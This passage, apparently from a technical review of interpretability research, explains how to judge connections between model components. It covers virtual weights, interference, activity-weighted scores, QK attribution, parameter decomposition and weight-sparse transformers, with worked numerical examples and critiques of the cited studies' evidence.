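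Positions affect the feature along two paths, directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Where one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would find a large connection and miss the second path that nearly cancels it.

Attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public", activates the feature. Attention contributes about as much at spaces and tabs as at line breaks, but spaces and tabs have strong negative direct weights to the feature. For example, with invented numbers, the feature might need an input of 10 and receive 12 from attention at both a line break and a space. A direct weight of 0.5 from the line break raises the input to 12.5, which activates the feature, while a direct weight of −6 from the space lowers it to 6,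 which doesn't. So the feature picks out line breaks mostly because other tokens inhibit it. The most effective weights into the feature, unlike the largest ones, include these negative weights and the weight from the line break.

Frequency probably contributes to this ranking. Effectiveness is an average over all tokens, and each position occurs only once in a context of 1,024 tokens, whereas spaces and line breaks are common in code. For the same reason, a connection that is essential in a few rare texts can score low on both measures.

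### How many connections can one remove?

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for training or scoring. The last column shows the rise in loss as the typical fall in the probability of the correct token.

| Virtual weights kept | Number left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
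|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 | 6.8% |

Removing 70% of the connections raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest virtual weights first gave a clearly worse model at every density. Keeping only the most effective 1%, which is about as many numbers as the original model stores, hurt performance badly.

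In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% had negative mean helpfulness. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to mean much, though tens of percent of all weights were helpful by a statistically significant margin. So we can't conclude that most of the removed connections were harmful.

Although the sample contains similar numbers of helpful and harmful weights, the positive helpfulness values add up to about 13 times the negative ones. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights spread over the whole range of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but those at the top were all helpful. Within each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training seems to have corrected the most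 harmful connections and left the rest.

Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights provide 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that it takes 13.6% to reach 99%. That 2.43% is still 8 million of the 331 million weights, almost three times as many numbers as the model stores. The estimates also come from removing one weight at a time, but removing two together can do less damage than removing either alone if their effects cancel, or more if they do the same job.

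### Ranking by size

The study gives good reason to distrust a list of a component's largest connections until someone has checked it against text. Such a list was right for the Chinese feature and wrong for "IN", and the sizes of the weights did not distinguish the two cases. This matters most for vocabulary projection, which produces such lists. For example, projecting the French feature would have suggested that it promotes Arabic.

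Discarding all weights below a cutoff can remove connections that matter, such as the one from the line break to its feature. A small weight with a frequent source and a plausible target can have more effect than a large weight that competing paths always outweigh.

The results are less informative about connections between heads. A composition score adds up the squared strengths of everything that passes from one head to another, so interference raises it as much as useful connections do. It is unknown how much of a typical score comes from interference, and studying a one-layer model can't settle this because none of its heads feeds another. Models with more layers have more routes along which signals can cancel, and most also have normalisation, which makes the size of a contribution depend on the text.

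The proportions may not carry over to other models either. The tiny transformer's loss was still falling when training stopped, and Olah and colleagues found that interference looks different in networks trained for longer. The measurements are also harder to make in larger models. Calculating helpfulness for all the weights required too much computation even in this model, and a transcoder with ten million features has around a hundred trillion pairs of features.

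Whether a weight counts as interference also depends on the choice of units. Some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and the four heads probably do too. A weight between such units can help one of their roles and harm another, which may partly explain why so many weights have small effects of either sign. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would need far fewer connections in a better set of units, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or by whether they begin or end a word. Other researchers change the model instead, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or split up its parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has checked such a split against a known amount of interference.

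A harmful connection is still part of the model. If an unusual text made "utions" a plausible continuation after "IN", the large virtual weight would raise its probability further. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. A description without these weights may be easier to read and still accurate on ordinary text, but it could miss what the model does on inputs unlike its training data.

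## Adding activations to weights, and changing the units compared

Checking against text shows that the weight from "IN" to "utions" is less important than it looks. ERA and TWERA include this check in their scores by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. Another remedy is to divide the weights into units other than neurons and heads, which often have several functions each.

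### The interaction score

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use both remedies. They approximate each weight matrix by thousands of rank-one weight components. Like a singular component, a weight component has a read direction v and a write direction u. It also has a switch g, which is 1 at tokens where the component takes part and 0 elsewhere. If the matrix receives the input x, the component writes u multiplied by e = g (v · x). The interaction score between an earlier component 1 and a later component 2 is

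interaction = (average of e₁ g₂ over all tokens) × (u₁ · v₂)

Here e₁ is the amount the earlier component writes at a token, and g₂ restricts the count to tokens where the later component is on. The last factor is the virtual weight.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the virtual weight is 2. The earlier component writes 3, 1, 2 and 2 at four of the tokens. The later component is on at the first two of these and at three other tokens. The products add up to 3 + 1 = 4, so their average over the ten tokens is 0.4. Multiplying this by the virtual weight gives an interaction score of 0.8.

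This is almost the formula for ERA, but e₁ can be negative because the switch doesn't depend on the sign of v · x. If the earlier component writes 3 at one shared token and −3 at another, the average is zero and so is the score, although the earlier component changes the later one's input by 6 at both tokens.

The switches come from an encoder that Cao and colleagues train, which takes the residual stream as input and switches on about 32 components per matrix at each token. The original model has no such switches. An attention head's output matrix, for example, is linear and has no off state. The encoder's values must also be good enough to reconstruct the stream, which should tie each component to a recognisable feature. The switched-on components must reproduce the matrix's output on the training text, but the full set doesn't have to sum to the matrix. The virtual weight in the score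 therefore connects two learned approximations and may differ from what the original weights contain.

### The IOI circuit in smaller pieces

Cao and colleagues split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced the IOI circuit through them on the sentence about Mary and John. For a single sentence, they use the contribution at one token instead of the average and ignore layer normalisation between heads.

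One component of duplicate token head 3.0 is active on repeated names, and one component of induction head 5.5 seems to signal induction. Each is among its head's top four contributors to two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. This agrees with the known circuit, but the ranking compares only components of the same head, so it doesn't show that 3.0 and 5.5 feed 8.6 more strongly than other heads do. The method refined connections that were already known, so it didn't have to discover them.

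The evidence that the component of 5.5 signals induction is also incomplete. Cao and colleagues gave the model a random sequence followed by an exact copy, and looked for components that were more active on the copy. A component that only detects repeated tokens would also pass this test, since every token in the copy has occurred before.

Cao and colleagues deleted one query component and one key component from the weights of head 8.6, which substantially reduced the attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John". A similar edit in head 5.5 removed the induction pattern. So these pairs of components help determine where the heads attend. But Cao and colleagues didn't cut any connection from one head to another, so the cross-head interaction scores remain causally untested.

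The labels they gave to the components are also open to question. They describe one output of 8.6 that feeds the queries of name mover 9.6 as suppressing certain names, and another as promoting male pronouns. Wang and colleagues, however, had found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position. In this one sentence, the repeated name, "John", is male and comes second, so the effects of name, gender and position can't be separated.

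### Allowing for softmax

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep heads and MLPs as their units and score what each one actually writes. For a later attention head, they calculate how much an earlier component adds to the attention score of each source position, then take the standard deviation across positions. This is 0 if the component adds 5 at each of three positions, and 2.4 if it adds 0, 5 and 0. The measure leaves out any amount added equally at every position, which doesn't change the softmax output but which a composition score counts in full.

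For a later MLP, the score is the square root of the sum of the squared dot products between the component's output and each neuron's read vector. In our first example, the early neuron wrote (0, 6, 0, 3), which added 9 to reader r and 0 to reader s, so its score for an MLP made up of r and s would be 9.

Neither score accounts for the receiver's other inputs. Adding 9 to a neuron whose input is −20 counts as much as adding 9 to one near its threshold. Raising one position's attention score from −20 to −15 increases the standard deviation, even if other positions receive nearly all the attention.

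Chen and colleagues tested the scores by ablation in five Pythia models. They summed each component's scores over all later heads, or over all later MLPs, on 1,000 sentences. Then they subtracted the component's output from the input to those heads or MLPs and measured how much the model's predictions on other text got worse. The table gives the average rank correlation between the summed score and the drop in prediction quality among components of the same layer.

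| Model | Components tested | Correlation, attention | Correlation, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The scores clearly predict something about the models' behaviour, but each correlation within a layer rests on only five components. Chen and colleagues chose these to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They also didn't compare the scores with the size of each component's output, which alone might predict much of the damage from ablation. Since every ablation cut a component off from all later receivers of one type, the result supports the total scores but not the scores for individual connections.

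Chen and colleagues also trace contributions backwards from a chosen head, dividing the credit among the components that supplied its queries, keys and values. They did this on 100 IOI sentences and ranked the earlier heads, leaving out layer 0:

| Expected connection | Median rank | Traces that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → queries of name movers | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate token heads → values of S-inhibition heads | 1 | 95% |
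| Induction heads → values of S-inhibition heads | 2 | 96% |
| Previous token heads → keys of induction heads | 3 | 98% |

The traces also distinguish between kinds of composition. The S-inhibition heads have a median rank of only 10 among contributors to the name movers' keys, and they appear in fewer than half of the traces.

The heads of layer 0 rank near the top for nearly every receiver on any sentence, so Chen and colleagues repeated the traces on control sentences with three different names. Head 3.0's share of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and head 5.5's from 3% to 0.25%. A score based on weights alone could not show this difference, because the weights are the same for every sentence.

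The layer-0 heads kept their credit, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the task. That may not be true of head 0.1, a duplicate token head in the IOI circuit. Its share of the credit rose from 10.8% to 14.7% when no name was repeated, but it could be writing a similar amount in both cases with different content, which a measure of how much it contributes would not show.

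### Which features attract attention

A head's attention score depends on the stream at two positions, so one can split it by pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions multiplied by activations, plus a bias and an error. If f is a feature with activation a at the query position, and h is a feature with activation b at the key position, the pair contributes

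a b (fᵀ W_QK h)

The factor in brackets is a virtual weight, and the activations determine how much of it the head uses on the text in question. One prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". With invented numbers, the main contributions look like this:

| Query feature (activation) | Key: "token after Mary" (3) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
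|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

In the real model, too, both matching pairs contributed and the mixed pairs didn't contribute strongly. The head therefore seems to attend to "Sue" for two separate reasons. Neither a total score of 13 nor a composition score could show that.

Kamath and colleagues tested such interactions by changing features. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should predict "Sally". They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the heads that carry information from "Sally" to the last token, and left those features in place everywhere else. The model then predicted generic aunts' names. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", they inhibited features for "opposite" on the query side, and the model began to predict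 synonyms of "petit".

Among the activity-weighted methods, this method comes closest to cutting a specific connection, because the edit affects a feature only where particular heads read it. But it still removes the feature's interaction with all query features at once. It also required editing 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate. Freezing the attention patterns of the unedited heads reduced the number of edits needed for the same effect by more than half.

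QK attribution explains a position's score but not how much attention the position gets, because the softmax also depends on the scores of other positions. A position that scores 13 gets hardly any attention if another scores 20. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions to the score at every position, including negative ones, but must look through them by hand to find out why the head gave little attention to the other positions.

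### The cost of choosing a corpus

An activity-weighted score depends on both the model and the texts used to compute it. Suppose a connection helps to close quotation marks in code and contributes 8 whenever both of its components are active. If that happens once in 1,000 tokens of web text, its average contribution is 0.008. If it happens once in 20 tokens of code, the average is 0.4. A second connection that contributes 0.5 once in 10 tokens of either kind of text averages 0.05, so it ranks above the first on web text and below it on code, although the weights are the same.

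Multiplying the virtual weight by joint activity is fine for finding which connections matter on a given kind of text. But it gives up part of the advantage of working with weights, because a score of zero may only mean that the corpus lacked text on which both components are active. The virtual weight alone would still show that they could interact, so it's better to report the two values separately than to report only their product.

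Cao and colleagues' method also depends on text through its components, which are trained on a corpus. If a mechanism is never needed on that corpus, no component has to represent it.

### Learning the units from the model's behaviour

Parameter decomposition also uses text to find the units, but with a stricter connection to the original weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list four requirements:

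- The components of each matrix add up to that matrix.
- Removing any combination of components that are inactive on an input leaves the model's output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.
- Each input activates as few components as possible.

The head that detected two features 60 degrees apart illustrates how this differs from singular value decomposition. That head read (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) and reported them along perpendicular write directions. Suppose the two features rarely occur together. We can then write the same matrix as the sum of two components with different read directions:

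| Component | Read direction | Reads from first feature alone | Reads from second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First singular component | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Second singular component | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First alternative component | (1, −0.58) | 1 | 0 |
| Second alternative component | (0, 1.15) | 0 | 1 |

Each feature needs both singular components but only one of the alternative components, so parameter decomposition should select the alternatives. These write along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which aren't perpendicular.

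The choice of how to divide the matrices also affects how strongly components align. A later component that reads along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with both singular write directions, but 0.89 and 0.45 with the alternative ones. The full matrix product between the two layers is the same either way.

The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun and colleagues, 2025), used components that could each have full rank. Stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) switched to rank-one components and tested them by random ablation during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire, 2026) added an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination of ablations.

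To see why an adversary helps, suppose 100 components treated as inactive write along the same line, 50 adding 0.1 and 50 subtracting 0.1. Removing a random half typically changes the total by about 0.5, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary can remove the 50 positive ones, which changes the total by 5. A decomposition that passes the adversarial test can't depend on large contributions that happen to cancel.

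This was the first parameter decomposition of a whole language model, a transformer with four blocks and 28 million parameters outside its embeddings. It produced 9,972 components. When the researchers repeated it with a different random seed and matched each component to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was only 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Components can differ between runs for several reasons, some of them harmless. But comparing write directions with later read directions would give different alignments in the two runs, so it would be worth checking which alignments appear in both.

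### Swapping what two components write

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute required by decomposing only what a model needs for chosen inputs. One large catch-all component per matrix holds the rest. During training, they ablate the catch-all on the chosen inputs, so that the small components have to perform the computation there, and leave it fully on for all other text.

One experiment on the four-block model used only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always continue with "np" and "pd". The prompts were decomposed together and then separately. Of the 77 components from the joint run, 69 strongly matched a component from at least one of the separate runs. Of those 69, 32 matched components from both runs, 18 matched only the numpy run and 19 matched only the pandas run. This is what one would expect if the components were real parts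 of the model and not products of a particular run.

They then studied a model with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, and found 248 components for the same prompts. Removing the components specific to one prompt stopped the model from producing that prompt's completion but barely changed its behaviour on other text.

In a second experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the write directions of two pairs of components in block 9, each with one component for numpy and one for pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaled them, and kept the read directions. The edited model continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. The training had never optimised for swaps, so this result is much stronger evidence than a high score.

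The swap shows that later parts of the model respond to these write directions as expected, but not which later components read them, because the experimenters measured only the output. They also tried only these two pairs, on short memorised phrases that are probably easy to isolate. If the model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may find just enough of them to reproduce the output and leave the others in the catch-all.

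It is unclear whether strict parameter decomposition works in much larger models. Cao and colleagues applied Goodfire's method to one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They then showed a language model five texts, four that activate one component and one that activates another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time, where chance is 20%. With Cao and colleagues' own components, it was right 62% and 57% of the time.

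Cao and colleagues also deleted components that seemed to affect a chosen feature and measured how much of the total change in features landed on that one. In Qwen-3-8B, their method's share was 6.7 times as large as that of random deletions, while Goodfire's was 0.9 times as large. Even with their method, only about 5% of the total change landed on the chosen feature, so the deletions mostly changed other features. They also ran Goodfire's method themselves, in a setting it wasn't developed for. Their own components are easier to read partly because they don't have to add up to the weights or survive arbitrary ablation.

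### Training a model with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to zero during training so that individual weights can serve as units. About 99% of the weights in their model of Python code are zero.

Sparsity makes a low alignment much more informative. Suppose the stream has 1,000 entries, and each read or write vector uses only 10 of them, chosen at random. About 90% of pairs of vectors then share no entries, so their virtual weight is exactly zero and they have no direct connection. In a dense model, hardly any pairs have a virtual weight of exactly zero.

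The entries of the stream also become meaningful, unlike those in a dense model, because rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single nonzero weights in such models have a short explanation. For each weight, mostly in MLPs, they proceeded as follows:

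1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a corpus the model's predictions changed most.
2. They gave these places, with eight tokens on either side, to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each of which predicts from the nearby tokens where the weight matters.
3. For each function, they ran the model with the weight present only where the function said it mattered, and again with the weight present only everywhere else.
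4. They kept the best function and tested it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the function applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions gives 2.3408, which recovers 20%. The score is 80%, the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%. A weight passes if the score is at least 75% and the function applies to no more than half of all positions. A function that picks half of the positions at random would score about 50%.

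The strictest version of the test uses ten separate samples of new text and requires a reliably high average. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that pass.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
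| Pythia-70M (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range of 12% to 31% doesn't match the strict results, which are the ones to rely on. Under the strict test, most nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained. The rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. In a less strict test, they differ by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stays the same.

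The passing weights can have quite specific roles. One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Another weight keeps the model from closing a quotation too early. The best explanation of this weight using only the current token scored −98%, but one that also used earlier tokens scored 83%. Explaining some of the remaining weights may therefore require a more expressive language than short tests on nearby tokens.

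A strength of these results is that each comes from an intervention on the model. But a single weight connects a neuron with one entry of the stream, and the test shows only when that weight matters. It doesn't test whether one neuron's output reaches another neuron, so it can't validate alignments between neurons, even in a sparse model.

### Readable circuits and dense models

Gao and colleagues also found small groups of weights that perform particular tasks and are simple enough to read. Drori, who trained the sparse and dense pair in the table, warns in the title of a 2026 post that *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. A circuit is faithful if it produces the answer in the same way as the full model.

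A small circuit can easily fail to do this. Suppose that in the full model, path A adds 4 to the logit of the right token, path B adds 3 and path C subtracts 5, for a total of 2. If we look for the smallest circuit that gets the answer right, we may keep only path A. On a text where B contributes nothing, the full model's total is −1, but the circuit still gives 4. The circuit gets the right answer and is easy to understand, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves. To find the mismatch, we need ablations in the full model or texts on which the circuit and the model should disagree, like those that exposed differences between the IOI circuit and GPT-2 small. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem by making their changes in the full model, but they don't test whole circuits.

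The results on single weights in sparse models don't carry over to dense models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training corpus. The rate drops from 9.6% in the sparse model to 1.5% in the dense one. Part of the gap could come from measurement, because single weights in dense models rarely have effects large enough to measure well. But that is also a reason to think single weights are the wrong units for a dense model. A mechanism found in a sparse model is at most a hypothesis about dense ones, since training with few weights may favour a different solution to the same task.

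Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to dense models once researchers find better units for them. The components from parameter decomposition are an obvious candidate. But two decompositions of the same model agreed with an average cosine of only about 0.5, so an explanation might fit a component that another run wouldn't produce.
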